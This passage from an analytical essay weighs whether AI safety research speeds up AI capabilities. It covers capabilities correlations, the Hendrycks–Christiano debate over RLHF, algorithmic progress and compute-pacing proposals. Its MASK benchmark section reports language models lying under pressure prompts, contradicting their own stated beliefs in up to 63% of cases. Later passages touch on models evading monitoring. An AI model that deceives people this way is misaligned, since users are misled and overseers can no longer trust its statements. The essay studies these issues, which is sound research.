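The figures above come from the preprint. The version in the NeurIPS proceedings uses 22 chat models and 24 base models, and the first component explains 71% and 72% of the variance. The two versions also classify GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, differently, which suggests that sorting benchmarks into "safety" and "capability" was partly a judgement call. The proceedings version counts GPQA as a capability benchmark, while the preprint counts it as a safety benchmark because researchers use it to study the supervision of advanced AI. The preprint reports a high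 capabilities correlation of 0.78 for it.

Most correlations are similar in the two versions, but some change sign, even though positive means safer in both. In the NeurIPS version, Ren and colleagues report correlations of 0.46 to 0.55 for MACHIAVELLI and conclude that power-seeking decreases with scale. The preprint has almost the same numbers with a minus sign, which would mean that power-seeking increases with scale. Because the sizes match so closely, the most likely explanation is that one version has the scoring direction reversed, and neither set of figures is reliable without checking. The result for BBQ's ambiguous questions also changes sign, from 0.29 in the NeurIPS version to −0.37 in the preprint.

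### Working on what scale does not solve

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post in which members of the team presented the paper, concludes from the analysis that researchers should "focus on safety problems that aren't solved with scale". The title refers to a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who observed that AI methods that exploit growing computing power eventually overtake methods tuned to a fixed amount of it. If larger models will fix a safety problem anyway, safety researchers can leave it to capabilities researchers. The post adds that little computing power may be available for safety once AI systems automate AI research, so safety researchers shouldn't use it for goals roughly equivalent to making models smarter.

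Ren and colleagues ask designers of new safety benchmarks to report the capabilities correlation and aim for a low one. They also ask developers not to claim safety improvements unless safety has improved relative to capability.

The advice for safety methods is the reverse, that a good method should raise the capabilities correlation. One test in the NeurIPS version measures whether models refuse to help with cyberattacks. Its capabilities correlation was −0.25 among base models and 0.55 among chat models, so more capable models tended to do worse before chat training and better after it. If a method achieves this for an important problem, later models can improve on that problem as they scale, and researchers can move on to something else.

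### What a correlation can and cannot establish

The capabilities correlation is evidence about whether general progress would help solve a safety problem, but not whether work on the problem has capabilities externalities. ETHICS has a correlation of 0.82 because more capable models recognise moral considerations better. A method for improving moral judgement would not necessarily make a model better at mathematics too. To find out, researchers would need the two-step measurement that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended.

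Ren and colleagues accept part of this. They say the Brier score may be a fair way to compare calibration methods on one model, and is misleading only across different models. But they doubt researchers will keep the model fixed once a benchmark becomes popular. Early work on robustness to corrupted images proposed metrics that controlled for capability, and later work moved away from them. They therefore prefer benchmarks with the control built in. Their concern about incentives is sensible, but it isn't evidence about the externalities of any particular method.

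A commenter on the forum post argued that capability and safety could rise together without one causing the other, because newer models are usually more capable and developers have usually also done more safety work on them. If developers began removing hazardous knowledge from their best models, WMDP's correlation with capability could turn positive even though the benchmark had not changed. Someone could also deliberately lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models that had received more safety training. One of the paper's authors agreed that the correlations are not causal and depend on the models and capability benchmarks chosen, but defended them as "a practical starting point" for finding problems that will persist. The author suggested comparing only models trained in similar ways.

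The sample is a weakness of the study. Eight of the 26 chat models are different sizes of Qwen-1.5, so there are fewer than 26 independent data points. All the models date from 2024 or earlier and are far less capable than the leading models of 2026. The results also depend on which kind of capability is measured. For the NeurIPS version, Ren and colleagues recalculated the capability scores using only mathematics benchmarks or only knowledge benchmarks. AdvGLUE, a test of robustness to altered text, had a correlation of 0.37 with the mathematics scores and 0.71 with the knowledge scores, which their threshold classifies as weak and strong respectively.

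Correlations also change over time. In the results that the ML Safety Newsletter reported in 2021, larger models did worse on TruthfulQA, but by 2024 its correlation with capability was 0.81. A researcher who had applied the test in 2021 would have picked TruthfulQA as a problem that scale would not solve. The forum post acknowledges this reversal and says it is reasonable to predict the same for sycophancy, one of the clearest examples of a problem that scale makes worse.

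Another commenter pointed out that a high correlation doesn't show how much scores improve. If a group of models scored 50.1, 50.2 and 50.3 in order of capability, the correlation would be a perfect 1, but the difference would be too small to advertise as a breakthrough. The commenter suggested also reporting how much scores vary between models. An author replied that the team had not thought closely about this choice and had used correlations because it wanted one standard measure.

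The correlation also doesn't show whether a benchmark is worth having. A test that scored models by coin toss would have a correlation near zero, and Ren and colleagues warn that a low figure may reflect a flawed dataset. A low correlation therefore cannot replace evidence that a benchmark measures the intended property. A highly correlated benchmark may still measure something important. The NeurIPS version says that measuring properties that improve with scale is still valuable, and that some safety problems will shrink without disappearing. The forum post similarly distinguishes benchmarks that researchers try to optimise, which its advice is about, from diagnostic ones, which check whether models have reached some level of ability. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu et al., 2026) offers a checklist for designing sound safety benchmarks.

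### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

The forum post had suggested replacing truthfulness benchmarks with ones that measure honesty or calibration alone. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduced one that measures honesty alone. The team came from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, and several members had also co-written the 2024 paper. The benchmark has about 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public.

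Each example concerns a fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to make a false statement, for instance by asking it to write a press statement that a falsehood would help. The model also answers separate, neutral prompts about the same fact three times, to establish what it believes. If the answer is yes or no, two indirect questions serve as a further check. A language model then converts every reply into a definite answer, and a program compares them. If the statement made under pressure contradicts the belief, it counts as a lie. Accuracy is measured separately, by comparing the belief with the truth.

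Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, and no model in their reported results was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. Among ten prominent models, the rate of lying ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty, though accuracy and honesty had looked like a single property on TruthfulQA.

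The negative correlation may exaggerate the trend. A model can be counted as lying about a fact only if it has a consistent belief about it, and larger models have consistent beliefs more often, so they have more opportunities to lie. The labels also match human labels only 86% of the time. But the main conclusion depends only on there being no strong positive correlation, and both weaknesses would have to be severe to hide such a correlation.

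Safety methods can also raise scores on the benchmark. Telling two small Llama-2 models to be honest raised their honesty scores by 9 to 12 percentage points, and adjusting their internal representations raised the scores by 7 to 13 points. Other researchers have since adopted the benchmark. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), for example, uses it and proposes another way to steer models towards honesty.

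### How much one factor explains now

The method works only if there is a general capability for benchmark scores to correlate with. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published after Google released Gemini 3 in late 2025, the research group Epoch AI applied the same kind of analysis to benchmarks created since 2023. The first component explained about half of the variance. This is less than in the 2024 study, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the benchmarks differ and Epoch AI had to estimate missing results. In a separate comparison of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73. Benchmarks from different categories correlated almost as strongly (0.68) as those from the same category (0.79).

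A weaker second component only just stood out from noise. Models that scored high on it were good at carrying out tasks on a computer and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the "Claudiness" in the title. A safety benchmark could be unrelated to the general score but still correlate with a narrower ability like this one, and the 2024 method would miss that correlation.

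Epoch AI considers two explanations for the general factor. A single underlying ability may improve everything, or developers may be working on many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. Benchmark results look much the same either way, though Epoch AI treats the second component as slight evidence for separate abilities. If one underlying ability drives a safety benchmark's score, the score should keep rising as models improve. If the score has risen because developers worked on safety alongside everything else, it could stop rising when they stop working on safety, however high its capabilities correlation has been.

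## Whether safety researchers should avoid capability gains

In 2023 Hendrycks defended the minimal-externalities rule against Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped develop training on human feedback at OpenAI. They argued on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, in the comments under an interview transcript. In the interview, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that progress on capabilities had let the company make its systems safer.

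Christiano thought this was a poor reason to build more capable systems faster. He cared about how safe AI systems are by the time they reach a given level of capability. The weak systems of 2023 weren't going to kill anyone on purpose, so replacing them sooner with smarter ones didn't reduce that danger. Smarter systems do make fewer accidental errors, such as crashing a car, but he considered these a small part of the potential harm. His view up to this point was close to Hendrycks's, but he thought avoiding safety work with capabilities externalities would be a bad policy, because researchers would give up realistic approaches to safety "in return for small delays in adoption".

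### How much acceleration a safety gain is worth

Christiano compared two imaginary projects. One yields 1 unit of safety and no capability, and the other yields 10 units of safety and 1 of capability. (A unit is an amount of progress that takes similar labour to find.) He preferred the second project, and suggested valuing safety work roughly like this:

Value = safety progress − X × acceleration of AI

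X is the number of units of safety it takes to make up for one unit of acceleration. If a unit of capability causes a unit of acceleration, the mixed project is worth 10 − X and the pure project is worth 1, so the mixed project is better whenever X is below 9. Someone could therefore believe that a unit of acceleration does eight times as much harm as a unit of safety does good, and still agree with Christiano.

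Ranking the projects by the ratio of safety to capability alone reverses their order. The mixed project scores 10, while the pure project's ratio is 1 divided by zero, which is treated as higher than any finite score. The pure project still ranks first if it has a small externality of 0.05, because its ratio is then 20. A ratio ignores size, so a trivial safety gain with almost no side effects outranks a large gain with modest ones.

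The example assumes that the two projects compete for the same effort. If researchers could complete ten pure projects with the effort the mixed one takes, they would get 10 units of safety with no acceleration, which is better for any positive X. Christiano's case therefore depends on his belief that the productive approaches to safety mostly have externalities.

Hendrycks replied with a distinction from ethics. A criterion of rightness determines which actions are right, while a decision procedure is the rule people should follow when they choose. A utilitarian may judge actions by their consequences and still advise people to keep promises without calculating each time. Hendrycks accepted an improved safety-capabilities ratio as the criterion, but he wanted researchers to follow the rule of minimizing capabilities externalities. His reasons were that researchers are uncertain about the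 effects of their work, face competition and large incentives to make models superhuman, and are prone to motivated reasoning. He also argued that if the field is to grow to many researchers, its explicit goal should be measurable. He allowed that he might be unusually risk-averse and that researchers wouldn't always meet the standard.

Bias can make a researcher choose a worse project. Suppose a researcher believes that a project offers 10 units of safety and 1 of capability, but the true figures are 3 and 4. If each unit of capability cancels X units of safety, the project is worth 3 − 4X, which is less than the pure safety project's 1 whenever X is above 0.5. A strict rule against capability gains would prevent this mistake only if the researcher noticed the gain. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves judged such gains too minor to tick a box in three of their sample x-risk sheets.

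An earlier forum post, *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, raised the same worry about bias. Its author suspected that safety researchers' relaxed attitude to capabilities came partly from motivated reasoning and groupthink, and proposed that one to four people spend up to two years studying the question. The author had also passed up ambitious capabilities projects, and someone else did each of them soon afterwards. This suggests that abstaining may gain little time, even if the worry about bias is justified.

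Christiano was not persuaded by the appeal to rules. He thought the question should be quantitative and had not seen reasonable rough calculations that supported an emphasis on externalities. Neither he nor Hendrycks gave a value for X. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives one reason to think X is above zero: if capabilities advance twice as fast, researchers have only half as long to use AI systems at each level of capability before stronger ones replace them.

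Christiano had more sympathy for a narrower rule, that safety researchers shouldn't scale up models faster to study safety problems sooner. Such work aims at capability, so its externality is larger. Researchers can also wait for the more capable models and do most of the same work then, much as Hendrycks and Mazeika had advised. But if researchers avoided every project with an externality, some useful work would never happen.

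### Commercial value and general capability

Unreliable systems are hard to sell. Christiano pointed out that any robustness work that improves practical ML systems makes products more valuable. He said this was also true of work on honesty, since confident false statements were keeping companies such as Google from deploying language models. He expected much safety progress to come from solving problems that people already have. He also complained that people seemed to use "capabilities" to mean anything that makes AI more valuable in the short term.

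Hendrycks meant general capabilities, which researchers can measure, not commercial value. He illustrated the difference with adversarial robustness, because methods that improved it lowered accuracy on ImageNet. He added that if robustness research ever became the best way to raise ImageNet accuracy, many capabilities researchers would take it up and safety researchers should move to something else.

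He conceded that safer systems are more likely to reach the market, so even pure safety work could hasten existential risks a little. But he thought this effect was very small compared with that of direct work on capabilities. Counting every such effect would also be too broad a standard, since any public discussion of existential risk may draw attention and investment to AI.

This is a reasonable way to make the rule usable, but it fits poorly with Hendrycks's main example of harm. He blamed an alignment team for helping to bring about ChatGPT, which made Google more competitive and sent billions of dollars into AI. Much of that harm came through commercial value. If investment matters enough to condemn that team's work, it is hard to ignore when judging other work that makes products easier to sell.

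People who want to slow AI development have since run into the same problem of definition. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies disclose how they divide their computing power, and that auditors check the figures. It counts any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if the work also improves safety. Serving customers doesn't count, except where the company trains on the resulting data. In one example, a slowdown cuts capabilities research from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. Dean and Larsen admit they have no crisp definition, but think the exact boundary matters little if companies can't use it to hide work with large externalities.

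Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, take a precaution much like Hendrycks's. They would rather label harmless work as capabilities work than label capabilities work as something else. They also treat activities that need little compute as negligible. That is sensible for a limit on computing power, but it gives no guidance to a safety researcher with an idea that needs little compute and might make everyone's training more efficient.

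### InstructGPT and ChatGPT

The training on human preferences that Hendrycks and Mazeika had criticised is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a reward model to predict which of two outputs people will prefer, then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its outputs higher. In early 2022 OpenAI's alignment researchers used the method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which was much better at following instructions. ChatGPT, released that November, used nearly the same method.

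Hendrycks argued that InstructGPT had made ChatGPT arrive considerably sooner, and that the resulting competition and investment were decisively hastening existential risks. Christiano blamed the release more than the research, because OpenAI had generated the hype by making ChatGPT available to anyone at its own expense. Anthropic had trained a very similar conversational agent much earlier and used it for research without attracting public attention. He therefore thought critics should object to laboratories seeking hype, not to safety research that makes products more viable.

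The two explanations are compatible, since OpenAI needed both a usable chatbot and a decision to release it. The comparison with Anthropic shows that a laboratory can do the research without a publicized release. But it doesn't show that RLHF would have arrived at the same time without safety researchers, because Anthropic's founders included people who had worked on it at OpenAI. Researchers who publish a method also lose control over how it is released, because any company can then build a product with it and publicize that product as much as it likes.

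Later results have made reinforcement learning look more important for capability. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index of many benchmarks grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the previous two. The speedup roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. On the same index, OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining result.

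These figures make it harder to dismiss safety researchers' role in bringing reinforcement learning into language-model training. They don't settle how much credit or blame RLHF deserves, because reasoning models learn largely from problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and the laboratories might have tried that without RLHF.

### Researchers, ideas and compute

Christiano also estimated that if safety researchers made up 10% of all AI researchers and completely ignored capabilities externalities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He reasoned that 10% more capabilities researchers would speed up progress by only about 3%, because researchers partly duplicate one another's work and progress depends heavily on compute. Safety researchers would add less, since they aren't trying to speed up progress. He called this a rough argument and said that facts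 about a particular case should override it.

If dangerous AI were ten years away, 1% faster progress would bring it forward by about five weeks. The extra safety work would then have to be worth more than five weeks of preparation, and Christiano clearly thought it was. But an estimate for the whole group can't rule out the claim that one project, InstructGPT, sped up progress far more than average.

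Another commenter doubted that safety researchers were average, arguing that they were unusually able to picture very advanced AI and looked for designs more interesting than "stack more layers", meaning larger versions of the same network. To this commenter, Christiano's early work on human feedback seemed to be a prime example. Christiano answered that capabilities researchers also had plenty of clever ideas, and that most such ideas were irrelevant to progress. He thought the field had persistently overvalued them and spent too little on scale. In his view, safety-minded people had sped up AI mainly by correcting that mistake, especially when OpenAI trained GPT-3, and they had done so deliberately, not as a side effect of safety research. He saw RLHF as another simple method that relied on scale.

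This reply looks weaker after what Anthropic disclosed in December 2026. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure includes post-training, but a reply there points out that the strongest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

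Other estimates of algorithmic progress are also high. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls to about a sixth of its previous level each year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that it falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year for levels that some model has already reached. Better methods have therefore mattered much more than Christiano's remark about stacking layers would suggest.

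Algorithmic improvements still depend on compute in two ways. First, researchers need compute to find out which ideas work, and Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, examines an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that AI caused 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research. After allowing for the extra compute that Anthropic would have wanted for experiments, Tadepalli reduces AI's share to less than 50%. Second, many improvements become more valuable as training runs grow, so some apparent algorithmic progress comes from scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers, in which one method makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient but quadruples the efficiency of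 a run 100,000 times larger.

Christiano's estimate can be roughly updated with a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli applies. The model assumes that software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. With compute fixed, 10% more labour speeds up software progress by about 5%, compared with Christiano's 3% for overall progress. If the effect of safety researchers rises in the same proportion, his upper limit of 1% becomes a little under 2%. The exponents are assumptions, and software is only one source of overall progress, so even 2% is probably too high. Kaplan's disclosure therefore weakens Christiano's claim that clever ideas hardly matter, but only slightly weakens his estimate that the average safety researcher has a small effect. It also does not show which of the algorithmic gains came from safety research.

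### Whether interpretability has made models more capable

Interpretability research, which the newsletter filed under transparency, studies what happens inside a trained model. In the 2023 exchange, Hendrycks called it "a reliably beneficial research area" and said he couldn't name a leading model whose gain in accuracy had come from it. Christiano agreed that its externalities weren't always big but thought they were often far from zero. He expected them to be most likely when the research succeeds in explaining what models are doing.

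Some small examples already supported Christiano's side. The method in *MLSN #7* for finding what a model internally represents as true was slightly more accurate than the model's ordinary answers. Hendrycks cited it in the exchange as honesty research without general capabilities externalities, and it does draw on knowledge the model already has instead of teaching it anything new. The commenter who admired safety researchers' ideas also predicted that interpretability would inspire better network designs, and linked a December 2022 paper in which new designs were tested on a task borrowed from interpretability research.

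Interpretability research did not produce the largest known capability gains. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives great weight to the Transformer, which replaced an older type of network in 2017 and 2018, and also describes a 2022 correction to the rule for scaling up training. This supports Hendrycks's view for the period he was discussing.

The public record is a poor guide to more recent models, because laboratories keep their best methods secret. Anthropic gave METR unusual access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could speed up other developers. If interpretability had helped a laboratory train a better model, outsiders might well not know. The available evidence is consistent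 with small externalities, but Hendrycks's word "reliably" is too strong, because the field's most valuable applications could be confidential.

### The case for stopping safety research

A later LessWrong post went much further than Hendrycks and called for AI safety research to stop, or to continue only in-house under security guarantees. The post argued that AI systems were still failing in obvious and manageable ways. If safety researchers fixed these failures, only the ones that people can't understand or anticipate would remain, and developers would get economically valuable work for free. Without that help, it argued, capabilities would advance somewhat more slowly, and the public would see the harm while it was still manageable.

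One commenter argued that more than ten people work directly on capabilities for each person who works on safety, so if all the safety researchers switched to capabilities and were equally good at it, they would speed up capabilities by less than 10%. If they stopped publishing instead, and this halved the speed of their work, progress on safety would fall by 50%.

The two percentages measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. Suppose dangerous capabilities and adequate safety methods are each ten years away. Even if safety research had been speeding up capabilities by the full 10%, removing that help would delay the danger by only one year, to eleven, while safety research at half speed would take twenty years. The reply is strong if current safety research is making progress on the problems that matter, but it fails if that research is useless for dangerous systems, because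 halving its speed would then do no harm. Several people in the discussion held roughly that view, and one wrote that safety research must bring working alignment closer by more than it brings dangerous AI closer.

Another commenter suggested working on problems that appear only in more powerful systems, because solutions to them have less commercial value today. Someone objected that researchers don't yet know what those problems are and would need the more powerful systems to study them. The suggestion resembles Hendrycks's preference for work with small externalities, which had met a similar objection.

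Stopping safety research would also free people and chips for other uses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses a model in which capability research gets 50% of compute, safety research 5% and customers 45%, and all three compete for the same chips. A company that closed its safety research could give some of that 5% to capability research, which would offset part of the intended slowdown.

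Many who want slower AI development also want safety research to continue. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) supports serious efforts to restrain it but rejects the view that the safety community should give up on technical work. The time gained is valuable partly because researchers can use it to make AI safe. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, especially emphasizes AI systems that can do alignment research. Such systems are an awkward case for the minimal-externalities rule, because one that can do good alignment research could probably do capabilities research too.

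Leading figures at the laboratories have proposed limits on the models themselves. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits based on how well models predict text after pretraining and on other measurements. Laboratories would not cross each limit until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but warned that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Anthropic's alternative would also take account of models' final capabilities, their ability to evade monitoring and their role in building new systems.

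Under a commitment like Pachocki's, a better monitoring method could let a laboratory train its next, stronger model sooner, even if the method didn't improve any model's general capabilities. The two-step measurement would show no externality. Whether the model's earlier arrival was harmful would depend on whether the milestone was demanding enough to make it safe.
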